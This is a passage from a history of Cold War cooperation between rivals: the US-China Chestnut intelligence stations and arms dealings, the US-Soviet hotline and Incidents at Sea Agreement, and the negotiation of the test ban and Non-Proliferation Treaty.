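American military transport planes flew the equipment to Beijing, where about two dozen technicians from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, trained the Chinese operators. At the end of 1980 Turner, who had grown a moustache as a disguise, came to inspect the stations, and Gates came with him to brief the Chinese on Soviet forces. Afterwards American technicians visited only occasionally, usually in pairs, because the CIA worried about how the isolation would affect anyone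 sent alone. One technician recalled that they could see the lights of Soviet missiles from the stations.

The project became public in June 1981, while Alexander Haig, by then secretary of state, was in Beijing. Time reported that the Chinese were monitoring tests at Leninsk, the town beside Baikonur, and at Sary-Shagan, where the Soviet Union tested missile defences. U.S. News & World Report said they were collecting data on new missiles, including their accuracy and number of warheads, and listening to Soviet military radio traffic. Time mentioned one station and U.S. News & World Report two. ThePrint and Gutman (2021) both name the sites as Qitai and Korla. Gutman's *CHESTNUT Program in PRC (Central Intelligence Agency)*, a request for the agency's records, cites public remarks that James Lilley, a former CIA officer and ambassador to Beijing, made in 1999.

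Declassified transcripts record the 1973 offer, but almost everything public about Chestnut comes from journalists and participants. The CIA and the State Department had not answered Perlez's requests for records when her account came out in 2022. The accounts broadly agree on the stations' existence, purpose and terms, but they provide no way to judge how far the stations made up for the loss in Iran.

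Through Chestnut, China also helped the United States check Soviet compliance with SALT II. Deng disliked US–Soviet arms treaties and had no part in this one, but his technicians were recording tests of the missiles it limited. China had its own reason to monitor those tests, since Soviet missiles could also hit China. The Senate never approved SALT II, but the US and Soviet governments said they would respect its limits, and the United States did so until 1986. The data therefore remained useful for arms control as well as for war planning.

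### Arms for China and for the Afghan fighters

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 removed most of the American reluctance to arm China. In January 1980 the Carter administration agreed to sell China military equipment other than weapons, and in June 1981 Haig offered weapons as well. Washington also let its European allies sell to China. British, French and West German firms competed for orders, and Peng finds that China's lack of money limited these sales more than any Western restraint.

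American commanders thought China was worth helping because it kept Soviet forces busy. The Nautilus Institute's *1980 CINCPAC China Assessment*, based on the US Pacific Command's records, says almost half a million Soviet troops were tied down along the Chinese border. Four years later the command believed that about 90% of Soviet ground forces in the Far East were committed to the confrontation with China, according to the institute's *1984 CINCPAC China Assessment*.

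On June 13, 1984, the two defence ministers signed a secret minute on three projects. The United States would help China produce anti-tank missiles, modernise its manufacture of artillery shells and improve the electronics in its fighter aircraft. The projects were mainly defensive. Besides strengthening China, American officials hoped that buying American equipment would give the Chinese army a lasting stake in good relations.

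The Pentagon's plans for that year show how limited the trust was. In them, the Pentagon told commanders to encourage China to let American aircraft fly over its territory and refuel there during a war with the Soviet Union, and to be ready to help China if the Soviets attacked it. In the same document, the Pentagon ordered Pacific Command to draft a plan for using nuclear weapons against Chinese forces. It dropped that order the following year.

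In Afghanistan the two governments had a common enemy in the Soviet army. The CIA bought rifles, machine guns and rockets from China and shipped them to Pakistan, whose military intelligence service passed them to the Afghan fighters. Chinese arms suited the purpose because many were copies of Soviet designs, so a captured rifle did not prove American involvement. China earned money and weakened a Soviet army on its western flank. Much of the public information about this trade comes from the memoirs and recollections of American and Pakistani officers, and estimates of its size vary.

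### The cost in Pakistan and elsewhere

Pakistan was also trying to build a nuclear bomb. In April 1979 Carter cut off most American aid to it because of its secret uranium enrichment plant. By December American officials suspected that China was sharing nuclear weapons information with Pakistan. They had no hard evidence, according to a note in the University of Maryland's digital archive, and in a report that month they called the nature and extent of the cooperation uncertain. Censors have blacked out most of the evidence that worried them.

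The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan within weeks, and the United States now needed Pakistan as a route for arms. On December 26 Brzezinski advised Carter that nonproliferation could no longer dictate American security policy towards Pakistan. In 1981 Congress waived the sanctions and the Reagan administration arranged a $3.2 billion aid package. By 1983 the State Department had concluded that China was helping Pakistan's weapons programme. That help eventually reached Libya too, where inspectors in 2004 found bomb designs with Chinese text that Libya had bought from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan.

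The common enemy seems to have led Washington to tolerate Pakistan's nuclear program. The United States resumed aid to Pakistan because of the war in Afghanistan. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and the aid was cut off again as the law required. The evidence that Washington also tolerated Chinese help to the program is more mixed. In 1979 Carter would have had to confront a new partner over suspicions his analysts could not confirm. By 1985 the evidence was better, but Reagan's officials still signed an agreement on civil nuclear trade with China. Congress attached conditions that kept it from taking effect until 1998. It is also unclear whether American pressure would have stopped China, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had its own reasons to strengthen Pakistan against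 India.

In April 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that China had absorbed American technology into its nuclear weapons programme, as the National Security Archive's *DIA Scoops Cox Report* (1999) revealed. China had obtained some of it through open contact with American scientists and some covertly. The agency expected the results to include smaller and more reliable warheads by the 1990s. That same month a White House directive called for upgrading some of China's defensive military capabilities.

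Peng adds that Western arms sales to Beijing also damaged relations with Moscow. Soviet experts on China had warned that the sales would harm US–Soviet efforts to reduce their weapons. Carter's hardliners ignored them, and Deng dismissed the warning as propaganda. The experts had an obvious interest in stopping the sales, and the invasion of Afghanistan did far more to wreck détente. But their warning was plausible, because the sales were meant to frighten Moscow and so were unlikely to reassure it about arms control.

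### Tiananmen and after

On the night of June 3, 1989, Chinese troops began shooting their way through Beijing to clear protesters from Tiananmen Square. They killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. On June 5 Bush suspended arms sales to China and visits between the two countries' military leaders, and in early 1990 Congress wrote the arms ban into law. Work stopped on the largest project, a contract worth about $500 million to put American electronics into Chinese F-8 fighters, and China cancelled it in 1990.

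Within weeks, Bush secretly sent Brent Scowcroft, now his national security adviser, to Beijing to assure Deng that he wanted to preserve the relationship. The embassies stayed open. Perlez describes the intelligence partnership as lasting a decade or so, which leaves its end date unclear.

The order of events makes it hard to say whether the alignment ended because the Soviet threat did. Gorbachev had made peace with China in May 1989, less than three weeks before the killings, but the Soviet Union lasted until December 1991. Public anger in the United States is enough to explain why Bush suspended arms sales, but not why no later president restored them. Nixon and Kissinger had courted Mao during the Cultural Revolution, which was far bloodier, because they wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union. By 1991 the United States no longer needed one. James Mann, a journalist whose history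 of the relationship Peng quotes, faults Carter's officials for dismissing the question of what would happen to it if its anti-Soviet basis collapsed.

But the Soviet threat did not guarantee cooperation even while it lasted. In 1973 China did not take up Kissinger's offer, although he warned of a Soviet attack. In the early 1980s Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and still massed on China's border, but Beijing began to stress its independence from both superpowers and quarrelled with Washington over US arms sales to Taiwan. In August 1982 the United States said it would gradually reduce the sales, which contained the dispute but did not resolve it.

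Trade depended less on a shared enemy than military cooperation did. In 1973 Kissinger put American exports to China at about $900 million and imports from China at less than $100 million. Total trade reached about $18 billion in 1989 and about $25 billion in 1991, while the arms ban was in force and the Soviet Union was breaking up.

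## Preventing accidental war: the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States cooperated with China against a common enemy, and with the Soviet Union to manage a danger to both countries, accidental war. In 1963 the two superpowers agreed to link their capitals by teleprinter, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. Neither agreement limited weapons, and both remained in effect after the Soviet Union dissolved.

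### Slow letters in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, negotiated mostly by letter. On October 26 a messenger delivered a conciliatory letter from Khrushchev to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. Embassy staff translated and telegraphed it to Washington, where it reached the White House at 9:15 p.m., according to the State Department's text of *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). Allowing for the time difference, the letter took about eleven and a half hours to get from the embassy to the White House. By the next morning Soviet radio was broadcasting a second letter with tougher terms, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess which offer still held.

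On October 28 Khrushchev announced by radio that he would withdraw the missiles. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA*, Dobrynin (1962) reported that his instructions had arrived an hour and a half after the broadcast because of a delay at the telegraph station. In *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy (1962) answered before the official text had reached him. Radio was fast, but anyone could listen, and part of the settlement was Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

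### How the hotline worked

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a hotline to 1958, when Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, proposed it to American officials. Both governments had made proposals by mid-1962, but the talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments signed the agreement in Geneva on June 20, 1963, and the line opened on August 30.

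The hotline was a pair of terminals that printed typed messages, not the red telephone later shown in films. The planners chose writing because it gave leaders more time to think and because a telephone call could lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations.

The Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (1963) describes how the hotline worked. A telegraph circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried technical traffic and served as a backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each government did its own translating. The two countries swapped four sets of teleprinters free of charge, and the Soviet Union bought its coding machines from the United States. Each government made the coding tapes for its own messages and delivered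 them to the other through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its other codes.

### What the leaders wrote in June 1967

The hotline carried no message of substance for almost four years. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that a message from Premier Kosygin arrived in Washington at 7:59 a.m. on June 5, 1967. Israel had attacked Egypt that morning, and Kosygin asked the United States to use its influence with Israel to end the fighting. President Lyndon Johnson's reply left at 8:57 and reached Moscow at 8:59, according to a typed note on the *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967). The two governments exchanged twenty messages during the six-day war.

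Johnson's use of the line on June 8 came closest to what its designers had intended. Israeli aircraft and boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, and American carriers sent planes towards it. Soviet ships were watching the carriers and might have thought the planes were joining the war against Egypt. Johnson told Kosygin what the planes were doing. Kosygin passed this on to the Egyptians and told Johnson so.

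Johnson also complained over the hotline that Soviet newspapers were accusing American forces of fighting for Israel. According to Simon and Simon, Moscow checked with its own ships, found that the charge was false, and dropped it from the Soviet press. Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats kept trying to rebut an accusation Moscow had already abandoned.

On June 10, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military", unless Israel stopped. Johnson replied without a threat that Israel was about to stop. He also ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, expecting Soviet ships to notice. The two men exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and the fighting ended that day. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to the calm American reaction.

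They also point out that neither leader had used the line in the three weeks before the war, when Egypt expelled United Nations troops from its border and closed Israel's route to the Red Sea. Kosygin's first message mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan were already at war. They therefore suspect that Soviet officials drafted it before the fighting began, to gain time for the Arab armies. This evidence is circumstantial, and they accept that Moscow may have lacked information.

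### Promises to consult, and the alert of October 1973

On September 30, 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to guard their nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use. They also agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident that might cause a nuclear explosion, and about unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of war. Each would also notify the other before testing any missile that would fly beyond its territory towards the other.

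The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in June 1973, was broader and vaguer. The two governments agreed to consult urgently whenever there seemed to be a risk of nuclear war between them, or between one of them and another country. The mention of other countries helps explain why Beijing denounced the agreement. China was an obvious target for a Soviet attack, and its leaders could take the text to mean that Washington would discuss such an attack with Moscow rather than oppose it. Moscow's first proposal had been worse for China. Under it, the superpowers would have renounced the use of nuclear weapons against each other but remained free to use them against anyone else. Kissinger insisted on a different text.

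Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, and the war seriously tested both the hotline and the new promise to consult. On October 23 Brezhnev used the hotline to accuse Israel of breaking a cease-fire that the superpowers had arranged (Brezhnev 1973, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*). His message arrived at 12:36 p.m., and Nixon answered 34 minutes later.

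The next night Brezhnev (1973) sent a far more dangerous message. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, he proposed that Soviet and American troops go to Egypt together and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. At this most dangerous moment, both governments bypassed the hotline they had built for such emergencies. Brezhnev sent his message through his ambassador, and the American answer went to the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m., according to the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*. By then American forces around the world, including nuclear forces, were on alert. Nixon wrote in his memoirs that words had not been enough and that Moscow needed the shock of a military alert. He used the hotline on October 27, after the worst was over, to explain that Washington had taken the threat seriously (*Hotline Message From President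 Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*).

### Collisions at sea

The two navies had meanwhile been risking collisions at sea to make each other give way. Soviet warships followed American aircraft carriers and tried to disrupt their operations, and American destroyers steered into the Soviet ships' path to keep them away. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016) describes how the destroyer *Walker* spent two hours on May 10, 1967, blocking a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan. One observer counted fourteen approaches to within 100 yards before the two ships scraped together. The next day the *Walker* collided with another Soviet destroyer.

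Nobody was hurt, but Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested allowing American captains to use their weapons. The Soviet navy's commander, Sergei Gorshkov, replied in a newspaper that it was easy to imagine what would happen if warships began shooting whenever they collided.

The United States proposed talks on preventing incidents at sea in 1968, but the Soviet Union didn't answer for more than two years. On November 9, 1970, a Soviet destroyer cut in front of a British carrier, the *Ark Royal*, in the Mediterranean. The carrier hit it, and two Soviet sailors died. The Soviet Union accepted the American invitation the next day. Governments seldom make such decisions in a day, so the collision may only have hastened one that was already close.

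Gorshkov and the American navy secretary, John Warner, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on May 25, 1972, during Nixon's visit to Moscow. Ships had to keep well clear of each other and avoid manoeuvres that would hinder the other side's formations. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, lists further rules. Ships on surveillance had to stay far enough away to avoid collisions, and crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships and had to approach them with great caution, especially carriers launching or landing aircraft.

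After 1972, a captain who turned away was following rules that both navies had ordered their ships to obey, so he no longer lost a game of Chicken by doing so, as he would have in 1967. But the agreement set no minimum distance, so captains had to judge for themselves what was safe. It also excluded encounters between submarines, at American insistence, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

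### Complaints between navies

The two navies dealt with complaints directly, through their attachés in each other's capitals, and officers from both sides met every year to review the incidents. At the first review, in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his officers to take no interest in secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, writes that the luggage of Weinel's Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Alekseyev, went missing on the way. When Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied that his people had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling everyone what an honest man Weinel was. The review led to a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

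The reviews exposed few military secrets, the usual difficulty with monitoring, because both crews had already seen each incident for themselves.

Winkler says that the number of incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade, though better relations might have calmed both fleets in the 1970s without any agreement. Pedrozo (2012) writes that over forty years the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe conduct between the two forces. This is probably too strong, since Winkler lists more than 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, as Bogart notes in *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book. The rules applied only on the high seas. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own.

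### Why the sea agreement outlived détente

The agreement's record after détente collapsed is more persuasive. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly harassing the *Harlan County*, an American landing ship that was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review, due in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviets could then claim the United States had broken the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans went, but refused the usual lavish entertainment. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the Soviet officers kept reminding them that it was not the Soviet navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

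The meetings continued under Ronald Reagan, on a smaller budget. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 their hosts took them to the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia. In 1983 Reagan's navy secretary, John Lehman, said the agreement had "worked very well". He said the Soviets had stopped some kinds of harassment after American complaints, and the Americans had changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers.

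That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the interference stopped. At the next review the Soviet officers were conciliatory.

The agreement was easy to keep because it took no ships away from either fleet, so critics could not easily argue that the other side had gained more. Each navy could also retaliate quickly if the other broke the rules. The Soviet navy seems to have valued the agreement because direct dealings with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services, according to Edward Melanson, a captain in the American delegation. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) reports that American and Russian officers were still meeting in July 2018.

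In September 1987 the superpowers agreed to set up a similar routine for nuclear forces through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff exchange notices of missile launches and other information that treaties require, leaving the hotline to the leaders.

### The record with China

Governments can abandon confidence-building measures more easily than they can rebuild trust. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. War on the Rocks (2026) cites this case in an article on the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026.

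The United States and China set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008, but American officials have often failed to get through when they most wanted to. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its crew of 24 for eleven days. After the collision, American officials tried for hours to reach anyone in Beijing who would discuss it.

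On February 4, 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry refused, saying that the United States had used force against a civilian airship and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

The United States and China also signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. It provided for regular meetings but, unlike the US–Soviet agreement, had no rules for ships and aircraft. At many of the meetings the two sides repeated their positions on whether American forces had any right to operate off China's coast. In 2014 they added rules of behaviour that were not legally binding, and dangerous encounters continued. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, had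 visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in 2024.

Beijing says that the danger comes from American ships and aircraft spying close to China's coast, and that they should prevent accidents by staying away. The defence minister, Li Shangfu, made this argument in Singapore in June 2023. On this view, rules for safe encounters would make the surveillance safer for the Americans and imply that China accepted it. The Soviet navy had less reason to object, since it sailed the world's oceans and spied off American coasts itself. An agreement between navies would also not cover the coast guard and fishing boats that China often uses to confront foreign ships.

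Another explanation, from some American analysts, is that Chinese officers and diplomats cannot talk to foreigners in a crisis until the party leadership has decided what to say. That fits the hours of silence in 2001 better than it fits 2023, when the Chinese ministry received Austin's request and turned it down.

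## The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1963–1970

Hotlines and rules at sea dealt with the harm that two nuclear powers might do each other. In the same years, the United States and the Soviet Union also tried to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They banned most nuclear tests with Britain in 1963. They opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, and it took effect on March 5, 1970. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has joined the treaty and promised not to acquire them.

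### Sharing nuclear technology, then guarding it

In the 1950s both superpowers were spreading nuclear knowledge. In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give material for civil use to an international agency. The two governments then competed to help friendly countries build reactors. According to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), a summary of research by Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller, Soviet efforts to shame the United States prompted the American offer, which Moscow then tried to outdo. Both governments soon worried that the technology would weaken their hold over the countries they were helping, so they cooperated in creating the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

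Twelve countries, including both superpowers and India, met in Washington in February 1956 to negotiate the agency's statute. Shortly before, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, had told colleagues that the American priority should be to "prevent, retard, or minimize" other countries' weapons programmes. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the agency, quotes this in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). She adds that the long official record of that autumn's conference on the statute uses "proliferation" only once, to warn about paperwork rather than weapons. The agency began work in 1957. Its accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, were meant to detect diversion of civil nuclear material to weapons, but at first they covered only projects that governments placed under them.

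The superpowers went further with their closest allies. Moscow promised to help China build a bomb before the two fell out. The United States began stationing nuclear bombs in Western Europe in 1954, and in 1960 a congressional committee found that American control over some weapons there had become dangerously weak. The Kennedy administration then ordered permissive action links for those weapons, coded locks that stop a weapon from being armed without authorisation. France had tested its own bomb in February 1960, and in March 1963 Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers.

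### The test ban

On June 10, 1963, Kennedy announced that talks on ending all nuclear tests would open in Moscow. When they began on July 15, Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that he would permit no inspections, and he withdrew an earlier offer of two or three, according to the State Department. The United States had been asking for seven a year. Instruments at the time could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington would not ban underground tests without inspections. Tests in the air, in space or under water were much easier to detect from a distance. Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, offered to ban only those tests, and the three governments initialled a treaty on July 25.

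The ban made a first bomb harder to develop, because a new nuclear state would have to test underground, which cost more. But it could not bind a country that refused to sign, and neither China nor France signed. In *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*, Maxwell Taylor, the senior American general, had already asked how the treaty would help stop proliferation, what pressure Moscow could put on China, and what the United States could offer France.

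### Kennedy's question about China's bomb

Kennedy hoped for more from Moscow than a treaty that China would ignore. Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary for June 21 that a White House meeting about the talks included a remark about a possible "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) shows that the government's published record of the meeting omits the remark.

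On July 15 Kennedy told Harriman to find out how Khrushchev thought China's nuclear development could be limited or prevented, and whether Khrushchev would take action himself or accept American action. Historians disagree about what Kennedy meant by action. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, argues that Kennedy wanted to discuss joint political steps and, if necessary, military ones. Lawrence Freedman doubts that Kennedy had anything specific in mind.

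Harriman raised the subject, but Khrushchev would not admit to any worry about China. He may have been sincere, but he also had good reason to hide any concern. A Chinese delegation was in Moscow that month for talks on the quarrel between the two communist parties, and a deal with Washington would have confirmed Beijing's worst accusations. He also had little nuclear help left to withhold from China. American analysts believed that Soviet help had ended by mid-1960, too late to stop work on a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, according to the Office of the Historian's text of *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63, July 24* (1963). China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964. In 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked Americans how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites.

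### A nuclear fleet for NATO

The superpowers both wanted a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but an American plan to share them with allies stood in the way. In December 1960 the secretary of state, Christian Herter, had proposed a NATO nuclear force, starting with five American submarines. Europeans doubted that the United States would fight for them once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. American officials hoped that a part in a common force would satisfy countries, above all West Germany, that might otherwise want their own bombs. In later versions, sailors of several nationalities would have served on each vessel, although only the American president could have released the missiles.

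Washington presented the fleet as a way to prevent a German bomb, but Moscow, less than twenty years after the war, saw it as a step towards one. Selezneva, in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, cites a Soviet article that compared the fleet to the appeasement of Germany in the 1930s. She also quotes Franz Josef Strauss, a former West German defence minister, calling nuclear weapons the "decisive criterion of sovereignty", but her source for the quotation is a statement by TASS, the Soviet news agency, which was not impartial.

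Only West Germany strongly supported the plan. The Pentagon thought the extra missiles unnecessary and preferred to consult the allies about nuclear planning. France pressed West Germany to stay out. By the end of 1964 serious discussion in NATO had stopped, but Washington would not formally drop the idea. Rusk, now secretary of state, had asked that year for permission to offer Moscow concessions on the fleet in return for help against China's bomb.

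The quarrel carried over into the first drafts of the treaty. On August 17, 1965, the United States presented a text to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva, that banned the transfer of nuclear weapons into the "national control" of any state without them. Soviet delegates pointed out that this would still allow a nuclear-armed fleet under NATO's joint control. The Soviet draft of September 24 forbade giving states without nuclear weapons any share in their ownership, control or use, even through troops under an alliance's command. This also threatened existing arrangements for some allied forces to deliver American bombs in a war. George Bunn, an American negotiator, told Soviet diplomats that those arrangements and NATO's nuclear consultations were not open to discussion.

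In early 1966 Moscow said it could sign a treaty that banned transfers to a multilateral group within an alliance. Bunn recalled that Washington took this as a hint that if the United States gave up the fleet, the Soviet Union would tolerate the rest.

### Rusk and Gromyko in New York

That September Rusk met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the United Nations. A secret Soviet summary of their talks, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), shows how much they already agreed on. Rusk worried about countries "in their seventh month of nuclear pregnancy". He mentioned India, which wanted to keep the right to set off peaceful nuclear explosions, and said that such a device would work just as well in war. He said India and Japan might cite the Chinese threat as their reason for wanting a bomb, but he called this a mostly false "alibi". Gromyko complained that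 India kept adding impossible conditions, such as disarmament steps by the nuclear powers.

Gromyko kept asking whether the United States would accept a ban on transfers to alliances as well as to individual states. Rusk avoided a direct answer. He complained of "theological rhetoric" about access and control, and joked that he could not give the Soviet Union a seat in NATO with a veto. Then he asked that his next remark stay out of the official record, and said that the United States and NATO had their own reasons for never letting West Germany fire nuclear weapons. The Soviet officials wrote this down and marked it in the margin.

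Two days later, on September 24, Gromyko conceded that the treaty need not forbid allies from consulting on nuclear matters, so the Pentagon's alternative to the fleet could go ahead. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, said that naming alliances in the text would rub salt in the allies' wounds. He suggested a ban on transfers to anyone "whomsoever", which could cover alliances without mentioning them.

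A small group of American and Soviet diplomats worked on the wording that autumn. The final treaty banned transfers "to any recipient whatsoever". Selezneva credits Gromyko with proposing this, but the Soviet summary suggests the idea was Foster's. By early 1967 Johnson had given up the fleet for good.

Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them, or control over them, to any recipient, and not to help any other state make them. Under Article II, the other states promise not to receive or make them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", which include explosives meant for peaceful uses, like India's. Giving nuclear weapons to a fleet owned by NATO would have broken Article I, because NATO would have been a recipient. The United States held that keeping its bombs in West Germany did not break the article, because American soldiers kept custody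 of them and so it had not transferred them.

American officials gave Moscow this interpretation in writing. Soviet officials answered that one-sided interpretations would not bind them, but went ahead with the treaty. Like the wording on Taiwan in the Shanghai Communiqué, the phrase let each government keep its own view of a dispute that neither could win. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) attributes the Soviet choice to fear of a German bomb, which worried Moscow more than American bombs on German soil. The ambiguity later led to a dispute, with Russia claiming since 2014 that NATO's arrangements violate the treaty.

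### What the treaty offered everyone else

On August 24, 1967, the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with Article III, on inspection, left blank. West Germany, Italy and four other countries already had their own inspectors under Euratom, the European atomic energy community, and did not want the IAEA to replace them. The final text let such countries deal with the IAEA as a group. It required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their civil nuclear material, but placed no similar requirement on nuclear-weapon states. The treaty defined nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

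In return, the other states got two promises. Article IV confirmed their right to civil nuclear energy and committed all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI committed all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it set no deadline and did not name specific weapons.

The historian Dane Swango, whose work Gavin and colleagues review, doubts that Article IV was much of a bargain. The United States was already helping other countries with civil nuclear power without requiring them to join the treaty. The offer appealed mainly to countries with no nuclear industry, while Washington was worried about those that had one. Article VI also achieved little at first, and at the treaty's first review conference, in 1975, states without nuclear weapons harshly criticised the superpowers' lack of progress.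 If the promises were so weak, it is unclear why so many countries joined.

### Why two rivals would collude

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, call the understanding between the superpowers collusion because the two states reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of other states.

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, both superpowers at first saw advantages in letting selected allies have nuclear weapons. But if one did so, the other would respond in kind, and allies with their own weapons were less obedient. The superpowers saw this loss of control with France and China, which Coe and Vaynman call "newly nuclear—and newly obstreperous—allies". Once restraint by both was worth more to each superpower than arming an ally alone, the choice changed from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, in which each did better by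 holding back as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

The superpowers' own restraint was not enough, since some countries could build a bomb without help. A superpower could threaten to withdraw aid or protection, but the threat would fail if the country could turn to the other superpower, so both had to refuse to support it. They also lacked the resources to coerce every country. Suppose thirty countries could build a bomb, and stopping each by force or pressure takes one unit of resources. If twenty-five of them want the bomb only because a neighbour might get it, a credible promise to stop the neighbours will satisfy them. The superpowers then need five units instead of thirty, to coerce the remaining five countries. A country that loses little by giving up the bomb may join on the treaty's terms alone, while another may want something extra, such as a military guarantee or reactor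 fuel. It makes sense to provide the extra whenever that takes fewer resources than coercion.

To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman collected data on how the superpowers reacted when a state failed to join the treaty or comply with it. The reactions fitted their predictions, and they concluded that the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced proliferation. In a debate published by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Coe says that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed any state getting the bomb, including some that were only suspected of interest in it.

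Leopoldo Nuti, a historian of Italy's nuclear policy, found errors in Coe and Vaynman's data. They list Italy as an early supporter of the treaty that needed no pressure, but Italy fought it hard and ratified it only in 1975. Nuti also disputes their claim that neither superpower interfered with nuclear matters in the other's bloc, because the United States used the prospect of nuclear exports to encourage Romania's independence from Moscow. These errors do not refute the theory, but they matter in a study that depends on classifying each country correctly.

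The two superpowers could each have opposed every new nuclear state for its own reasons, so the diplomatic record is better evidence of collusion than the pattern of their reactions. In New York, Rusk proposed looking for common wording. The United States had not yet discussed the new approach with its allies, so he asked for strict secrecy. Gromyko suggested that the nuclear powers work out the text among themselves before informing the Geneva committee.

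### Germany, China or France

Nuti thinks the superpowers changed course because the Soviet Union was catching up in long-range missiles. Once American cities were vulnerable, Washington could no longer risk sharing nuclear weapons with allies who might drag it into a war, and both sides wanted to settle the situation in Europe. Moscow's main worry was always Germany. Nuti quotes a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations as saying that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that a bomb in India or Pakistan would not cause serious international tension. Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974.

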